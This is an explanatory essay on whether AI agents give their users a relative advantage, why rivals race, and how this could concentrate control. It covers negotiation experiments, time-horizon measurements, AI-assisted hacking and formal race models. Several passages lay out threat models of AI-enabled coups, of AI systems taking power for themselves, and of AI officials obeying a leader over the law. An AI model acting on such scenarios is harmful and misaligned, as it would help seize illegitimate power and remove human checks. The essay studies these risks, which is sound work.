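# AI Agents, Competitive Advantage and the Risk of Concentrated Control

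## What is being asked: agents, advantage and control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. Companies want agents because they may do work faster or more cheaply than staff can. Governments and armed forces want them for much the same reasons, and because a rival might adopt them first. Researchers in AI governance worry about two risks, either of which could occur without the other. The first is that actors who fear falling behind may deploy agents sooner, and with less care, than they would if they could all agree to wait. The second is that a small number of people may gain an advantage that lets them overrule everyone else and stay in that position.

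The worry about control grew out of older research on algorithms and social power. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, applied it to agents before there were many to study. They expected firms to adopt agents because systems that need less human intervention cost less to run, and they thought armed forces might follow one another into an "unsafe race to the bottom". They saw two ways ordinary people could then lose influence. Societies might hand so many decisions to agents that no human holds much power, or power might concentrate in the "coding elite", Burrell and Fourcade's name for the developers, executives, investors and professors around the technology. The evidence at the time was thin, and for the second possibility it was mainly that industry laboratories already produced most large-scale machine-learning results. Chan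 and colleagues also granted that deployed AI often fails, which should discourage buyers, but judged that hype and investment would drive adoption anyway.

### What counts as an agent

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and find it in the AI companies' own documents. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is based on who decides on the method, and covers language models that direct their own process and tool use. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, has a more usable test, under which an agent is a system that keeps a memory of its state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, calls on outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step.

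Ordinary automation, a chatbot and an agent would each handle a company's unpaid invoices differently. Ordinary automation sends a reminder on the thirtieth day because a programmer wrote that rule. A chatbot drafts a reminder when an employee asks for one, and the employee sends it. An agent is told to collect the money. It looks up who owes what, decides whom to write to, sends the messages, reads the replies and may offer a customer a payment plan without being told to.

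Chan and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where the operator supplies a goal without the method. Their other marks of agency are acting on the world directly, behaving as if pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and working without supervision isn't enough to make a system an agent. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues consider them autonomous but not agents.

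How far a system acts as an agent also depends on whoever sets it up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, contrasts Siri and Alexa, which turn back to the user at most steps, with a coding agent such as Claude Code, which can run through many steps from a single prompt if its user configures it that way. Within the limits of its tools, an agent's settings determine how much it does before anyone checks, and someone in a hurry can choose those settings badly.

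An agent gets its goals from a person or organization, which economists call the principal. The standard problem they study is that human agents have interests of their own. An employee may shirk, leak information or refuse an order, which is a nuisance for the principal but often protects everyone else.

### Being better off and being ahead

Suppose two delivery companies both use agents to plan their routes, and each cuts its costs by a tenth. Each has an absolute advantage, meaning it is better off than before, but neither has gained on the other. If only one company uses agents, it also has a relative advantage, meaning it is ahead of its rival. It can undercut the rival, which is then in trouble even though its own vans and routes haven't changed.

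*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the idea into a formula for two competing economies:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The Greek letter ψ (psi) stands for how much the rival's capability counts against one's own. If both sides have a capability of 10 and ψ is 0.5, each scores 5. If one side pauses at 10 while the other goes on to 20, the score of the side that paused drops to 0, even though its capability has not changed. If both go on to 20, each scores 10. If ψ is 1, however, both sides score 0 before and after the same doubling.

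The formula takes ψ as given, but scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how large it is. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explains that neoliberal institutionalists expect a good deal of cooperation because they assume states mainly want to be better off, while structural realists expect conflict because they assume states mainly want not to fall behind. Course material from the Open University quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that even large shared gains do not bring cooperation while "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Relative advantage matters most where one side can use its gains against the other, so ψ is probably large between hostile armies and small between two countries' health services.

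### Power and concentrated control

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, take their notion of power from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whether that probability rests on money, votes, guns, charm or anything else. Because power in this sense is a probability, a person can have it without ever using it.

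Concentrated control means that a few people can secure the outcomes they want against everyone else's resistance. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, where a small group makes all the important decisions about the future. The profile points out that even seizing the most powerful government on earth would fall short of this. Lesser degrees of control also matter, and for those it helps to name the domain, since a founder can have complete control of a company without any control of the country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

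Market concentration, in which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or inputs, is different from concentrated control. AI markets are highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These are good reasons to watch the companies, but none of the companies can make laws, and their governments can still tax them, sue them or break them up.

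Nor does wealth inequality settle the matter. Rich people have more means of getting their way, but they want different things and obstruct one another. 80,000 Hours sets the roughly $1 trillion that the three richest men hold between them beside some reminders of how spread out resources still are: by its count no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company takes in even 1% of it. (The company figure is for revenue, which counts sales rather than value added, so it flatters the companies.)

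AI systems might also take power for themselves. This is a separate risk from people using AI to take power, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two and that many scenarios would involve some of both. Someone who wants to rule through AI agents needs them to obey, and if he suspects that they might turn on him, he has a reason not to try. Safety research that makes AI systems more reliable would weaken that deterrent.

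Entrenchment is the use of power already held to make its loss less likely. A party entrenches itself when it redraws districts in its own favor, but not when it wins five elections because voters like it. Stead and Hobbs build entrenchment into their definition of extreme power concentration, which covers only an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. It seems better to separate concentration from entrenchment, asking first whether a few people hold control and then whether they could lose it. Some of what Stead and Hobbs list as entrenchment can also happen without anyone planning it. For example, a society may become unable to do without AI systems. That dependence becomes entrenchment in the strict sense once someone exploits it.

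### Three test cases

A firm with 90% of a market can set its prices, and its customers have to accept them. Weber discussed monopolies of this kind and held that the ability to dictate terms of trade does not by itself amount to authority, because nobody obeys the firm's orders simply as orders. In a country where the law works, the firm has a concentrated market but no concentrated control, because it still pays when a court rules against it. That would change if the government came to depend on the firm so heavily that officials no longer dared to enforce rulings against it. Weber thought such transitions were gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. The firm could therefore gain concentrated control as the law weakened, even if its market share stayed at 90%.

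An elected leader with a loyal AI civil service is a harder case. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the US Department of Justice, argues that American civil servants are independent more because governing millions of employees is practically impossible than because of their formal authority. AI could remove that obstacle by acting as the president's "cognitive proxy", carrying his preferences into decisions at every level. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly because a later administration could prosecute them, and sometimes tell Congress or the press. These checks might disappear if AI replaced human staff, because AI systems would by default have no such motives. The article also acknowledges that a more obedient executive could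 be more efficient and more responsive to voters.

This leader does not hold concentrated control while voters can remove him and courts can stop him. But a court's order takes effect because officials carry it out, and here the officials are machines that follow the leader's orders. Much depends on whether the builders designed the system to obey the leader or the law. If it obeys the leader, it may take little more to reach an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes a state using AI systems in place of human accomplices.

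The definitions differ on whether a company holds concentrated control if it has an unreleased model that no government can match. Companies already deploy some models without releasing them, as 80,000 Hours notes. For Stead and Hobbs, the company must be using its power to disempower people. On Weber's definition, it is enough that the company would prevail if someone resisted, though an outsider may be unable to tell whether it would. The government still has police, courts and the means to cut off a data centre's electricity. If those would work, the company has only a commercial advantage. If the model could defeat them because the company's lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage (one large enough to let its holder dominate all others), its directors already hold concentrated control, even if they don't realise it. It also matters how many people inside the company have to cooperate,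 since directors who need two thousand engineers to run the model must persuade them all.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worry runs as follows.

1. Agents give those who use them an advantage.
2. Rivalry makes actors adopt agents faster and less carefully than they would jointly choose.
3. The advantage grows and stays with a few.
4. Agents replace the human cooperation that limits power.
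5. Those who hold control can keep it.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support the worry about speed. Premise 2 requires only that rivals believe in the advantage, so armies could race towards something that turns out to be worth very little. The worry about control requires more than these two premises.

Premise 3 is about how large an advantage is and how long it lasts, and it fails if laggards can catch up easily. It is also in slight tension with premise 2, because rivals race hardest when they are close together, and the race soon ends if one of them pulls far ahead. The premises are compatible if the fear of a runaway lead drives the racing, or if a close race comes first and the lead opens up later.

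Premise 4 is probably the least familiar. Weber observed that ruling a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, and that a staff bound by material interest alone is unstable, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command. Large undertakings have also needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, a figure 80,000 Hours uses to show what an AI workforce might replace. What premise 4 describes can do damage even if premise 3 is false. A head of government who already commands a state needs agents good enough to stand in for his officials, not a lead over anyone in AI. Rozenshtein thinks the mechanisms he describes are possible with present tools or those of the next few years.

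If premise 5 holds, a bad period would become a lasting one. Dictators have always died, and strikes and uprisings have sometimes worked because rulers needed workers and soldiers. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove both limits, because a government run by AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's values, and people whose labour is no longer needed have little to bargain with. The point about labour, at least, holds only if machines do all the economic and military work, which is a far stronger assumption than anything in premise 1.

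## What AI agents add to the power of those who run them

Premise 1 is that agents give their users an advantage. Rivalry and control depend on relative advantage, so the evidence has to show that users of agents get ahead of others. Most studies of agents don't measure this.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between one party's agents and another's into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, know-how and whether a provider offers one in their country. Access to a model isn't enough, because turning a model into a working agent takes additional software that is still new and comes from only a few providers.

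An agent's quality covers the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and its behavioural tendencies. An aggressive manner, for example, may help an agent haggle but make it unsuitable for customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most. Two law firms might use the same model, but if only one connects it to the court's filing system, that firm's agent can file documents while the other's can only give advice.

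Quantity is the number of agents someone can run at once. Ten agents can follow ten leads in parallel, and the research that Sharp and colleagues review finds larger gains from this on harder tasks. It also finds that the returns may fall sharply when the agents are very alike, because they keep producing the same answers, and that mixed groups do better.

Older technologies also differed in price and quality, but AI agents let one person delegate far more work without hiring more people. A better spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the accountant still has to operate it, so the firm's output depends on how many accountants it employs. Someone who hands a goal to an agent can hand over a hundred more the same morning, which Sharp and colleagues liken to directing a distributed workforce. The user is then limited by money for computing and by the attention it takes to set goals and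 check results. Agents may also face each other directly, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's, so the outcome may depend on which side has the better agent.

Agents do not have to favour the strong. Sharp and colleagues point out that they could let a start-up run operations that used to need a large staff, or compare prices for shoppers who have no time to do it. Who benefits depends largely on which of the dimensions stays scarce. Availability will probably even out as providers compete for users with cheap basic agents. Quantity looks harder to equalise, since a thousand agents cost roughly a thousand times as much to run as one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the AI use of its median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices, which few small companies could afford for each employee.

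### A workforce made of copies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, work out how large the quantity could become. Their unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. They start with a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that in 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and in practice chips run at about 40% of capacity, which gives

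10^8 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^22, or about 10^23 FLOP/s.

Estimates of the computation a human brain does run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing the company's total by each end of that range gives

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 10^6 (a million copies)

10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10^10 (ten billion copies).

The copies would also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker works about 1,800. Taking this into account, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the copies would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion workers. By comparison, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide.

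The result depends on AI matching humans "on a per-FLOP basis", meaning that it gets as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. The calculation assumes this rather than establishing it. If AI needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain for the same work, the range would fall to between a thousand and ten million copies. Davidson and colleagues think the true number is nearer the top of their range or above it, partly because they read recent progress as support for the lower estimates of how much computation the brain does, and partly because they expect AI to find more efficient ways of running AI.

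There are two more reasons for caution. The calculation assumes the company uses every chip it has to run the copies, leaving none for customers or for training the next model. The copies would also closely resemble one another, and Sharp and colleagues expect returns to drop in that case. Ten billion copies of one model might be very good at processing separate invoices but much less good at finding a new idea.

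The calculation concerns a hypothetical kind of AI in 2030, so it isn't evidence that anyone has an advantage now. But it does show why someone who believes the assumption would very much want to be first.

### When agents bargain with each other

The most direct evidence on relative advantage comes from experiments that set stronger agents against weaker ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with itself, then replaced it with a weaker model in one of the two roles. Compared with the even match, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weaker sellers took in 7% to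 14% less. Those percentages are of the sale price, so a seller with thin margins would lose a far larger share of its profit.

OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices in both roles but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit, even though its prices were slightly worse than o3's.

In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in a week-long market. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents did all the buying and selling. Anthropic ran four versions at once, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. A broken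 folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic sells the better model, and the volunteers were its own staff, so an independent replication would be useful. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus may have picked better opportunities, in which case the figures overstate its skill at bargaining. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the earlier experiment.

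People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals received an average rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

One objection is that the advantage disappears once every rival buys the same agent, and Anthropic's price data gives some support to this. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, but $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The averages cover different deals, so the gap is only a rough guide. If everyone upgrades, people may still gain from easier trading, but nobody is ahead and everyone pays for the better model.

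The most capable agent does not always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew something about demand that the seller did not. Capability clearly protected against blunders. When the weakest models negotiated, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost one party money, and with the best models none did. But who got the larger share of the gains depended more on the provider than on capability. As sellers against the best models of other providers, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the gains and Google's Gemini kept 48%.

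The strongest influence on the split was how patient the operators had told the agents to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. In Anthropic's market, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. The results may be compatible, because Liang and Xu's patience setting was a number that both agents had access to and could use in their reasoning, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly asked for a style of bargaining. Either way, a setting is a poor basis for a lasting lead, because a competitor can change its own in an afternoon.

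Better information doesn't reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) told negotiating agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately, but they often made concessions without asking for anything they valued in return, and the opening offers largely decided the final deals. A company that knows a lot about its rivals may gain little from giving that knowledge to such an agent.

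### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Bargaining is a narrow skill. Many researchers use a broader measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks and testing models on the same ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks, which have checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

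The estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were systematically off, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

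A more serious worry is that tasks with checkable answers may overstate what the models can do. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than automatically. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

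Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work to argue that METR-style estimates overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can finish with 80% reliability. He puts the overstatement at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The comparison is imperfect because Naam infers the METR-style figures from Epoch's capability index, and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, so large a gap is hard to explain by method alone. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, which is useful but far short of a 27-hour horizon.

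Even taken at face value, a time horizon measures the capability a buyer gets, which may give no advantage over a rival. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and the rival can subscribe to those too.

### From faster tasks to stronger organisations

A company can speed up many tasks and gain little from it. Suppose a software product takes 30 days, with 10 spent writing code and 20 spent agreeing what to build, reviewing it and getting customers to install it. An agent that writes code ten times faster saves nine days, so the product now takes 21. If reviewers need longer because nobody on the staff wrote the code, the saving is smaller. Sharp and colleagues note that results also depend on how well an organisation fits agents into its work and on what its people already know. Two firms with identical agents may therefore gain very different amounts, so some relative advantage can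 remain even after everyone has bought the same product.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is evidence against the view that agents have already made business as a whole far more efficient, but it is weaker evidence against the view that they give some firms an advantage over others. If one firm uses agents to take customers from another, the gain and loss offset each other and the average may hardly change. The average also includes every firm that makes no serious use of agents.

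Mistakes also reduce the gains. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the worst-performing buying agent accepted deals above its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, and some agents paid more than the list price after revealing how much they had to spend. One agent in Anthropic's market bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but even rare errors matter to a company that lets thousands of agents sign contracts. Paying people to check every contract would remove much of the reason for using agents.

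### Attackers can afford mistakes

Criminal hackers will probably benefit from unreliable agents earlier than most organisations do. An attacker whose agent fails to break into 999 companies but gets into the thousandth may still profit, whereas a bank whose agent got 999 of every 1,000 payments wrong would soon go out of business. Attackers also don't have to persuade colleagues or customers before changing how they work.

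Events in autumn 2026 fit this expectation. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but we can't tell how many from the count alone. In early December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues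 new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These attackers gained an advantage over other people, which most studies of agents cannot show. Their lead may be fragile, however. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers are therefore ahead mainly of victims who neglected ordinary precautions. They also gained their advantage with cheap, widely available tools, which counts against the idea that agents mainly strengthen those who are already powerful.

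### Who is ahead and who expects to be

Outside the laboratory, attackers have the best-documented relative advantage. The side with the stronger agent usually has an advantage in negotiations too, though the evidence comes from simulations and one office market, and the advantage may last only until the other side upgrades. AI developers may also be gaining an advantage from agents that speed up their research. For most other companies, and for governments and armed forces, the advantage is still mostly an expectation. None of the studies above shows that using agents helped a company take sales from a competitor or helped one army gain on another.

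Expecting an advantage can be enough to make companies and governments adopt agents. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that agents will let its competitors take $50 million of its profits, and that it could prevent this by spending $2 million on agents now. Waiting has an expected loss of $5 million, so buying is the better bet, even though the company thinks agents will most likely make no difference. A defence ministry could reason the same way about the risk of losing a war.

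Experience may do little to correct mistaken expectations. The people Haiku represented couldn't tell they were getting worse deals, and a company that loses a contract rarely learns whether a better agent would have won it. A manager who hears that a rival has bought stronger agents has very little evidence to check the rumour against.

METR's trend can support either adopting agents now or waiting. An organisation that waits until agents are reliable before learning to use them may start late. But if agents improve this quickly, one that waits a year can buy much better agents and learn from others' mistakes. Waiting is sensible where a latecomer would lose a few sales and then catch up. It looks reckless to anyone who takes Davidson and colleagues' calculation seriously and thinks the first to control millions of capable copies could shut everyone else out.

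## Why rivals move faster than they would choose to

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask why a joint slowdown is so hard to arrange if every firm would prefer one.

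In Premise 2, "racing" means that rivals move at a speed they would all reduce if each could be sure the others would too. Two companies that both hurry because they think the rewards justify the risk are not racing in this sense, since a promise by one to slow down would not change the other's mind. Formal models help distinguish the two situations.

### One prize and one decision

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level determines the risk for everyone, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. *Safe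 Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later built on this model to study whether firms should promise to give away extreme profits.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. When a team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. Teams with no enmity don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

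Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ (delta). If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

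To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80%. A leader whose lead is larger than the enmity can take every precaution. The safest race in this model is therefore one with a leader that is far ahead, which is also the race most likely to end in concentrated control.

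Adding teams tends to increase the danger because it narrows the capability gap between the top two. If capabilities fall at random across a range, that gap is on average a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams matters most when winning the race depends more on taking risks than on skill.

They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this an information hazard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how little safety it would have to give up to win. Without that knowledge, it has to weigh a definite increase in risk against an unknown improvement in its chances of winning.

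The teams in this model all choose once, at the same time, so none of them can see a rival slow down and then do the same. Hassabis and Amodei would presumably want a pause to work through that kind of response.

### When firms can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, tends to rise the further ahead of safety the firm gets. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Before that, firm i's profit at any moment is

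e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where e is now the mathematical constant, A_i is the firm's own capability and A_j its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The role of β is much like that of ψ in the earlier formula for relative advantage.

Each firm can pace, moving at speed g to stay level with the safety threshold, or race at speed 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which changes over time. They then look for equilibria, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

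| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

Each cutoff equals the extra profit growth a firm gets from racing instead of pacing. If both firms race, each gains extra capability at the rate 1 − g, but the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better by racing together. If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, the rival's progress continues regardless, so the firm loses the full (1 − g)α of growth. As long as the hazard is lower than that, racing is the best response to a rival that always races.

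With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens. For each unit of its initial profit rate, the leader earns 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is under 2%, but the leader races, even though both firms would be better off if both paced.

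Only this middle region clearly fits premise 2. When the hazard is low, the firms race because the speed suits both of them, and even a perfectly reliable agreement wouldn't make them want to pace. Other people might still object, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. In the middle region, the firms are trapped, but they can escape if each comes to expect restraint from the other. The result for high hazards rules out firms that race under all circumstances, but not every dangerous pattern. Even firms that are willing to pace may race if they are already far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

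Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing, but secrecy makes it harder. AI companies can use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also model a case in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, L, until deployment. If safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. With a six-month delay and safety advancing at half of full speed, the lead is three months of racing. For intermediate hazards, and with a limit on how high the hazard can go, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could in effect shorten it.

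This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who saw knowledge about rivals as dangerous. But in their model each firm decides only once, so it can use information about a rival only to undercut it. When firms can respond over time, visibility deters cheating, because a cheater knows its rival will soon start racing too.

More transparency doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes, and they always do if each has too little trust that the other is rational. But if news travels somewhat faster, each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and even better monitoring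 can restore it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much time is lost to racing, which the previous two models do not. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The risk of a catastrophe grows with capability and with the pace of progress, and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

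Two forces push the companies to move faster than they would jointly choose. The first is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A company that speeds up bears only a third of the risk it adds, and the other two bear the rest. The second is a contest for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. This comes at the rival's expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

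To compare the forces, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before it is worth accepting. If a common rule binds every company and maximises their joint payoff, the answer is just the monthly discount rate, r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a company that races against N − 1 others, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ (kappa) is how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this gives

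3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

A month of delay therefore has to do 33 times as much good before a racing company accepts it.

| | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
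| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts research, and progress continues mainly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, so the share of the added risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first, as in the second row, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%.

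Gan also finds that more competitors make each company race harder. Two companies would each spend 11% of their computing power on research, while four or five would each spend 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that adding companies doesn't change the total hazard if they all do the same amount of research. If each newcomer adds a hazard of its own, companies may do less research as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. By Gan's account, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed.

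One company can achieve only a little by holding back alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. A voluntary promise by all three companies wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

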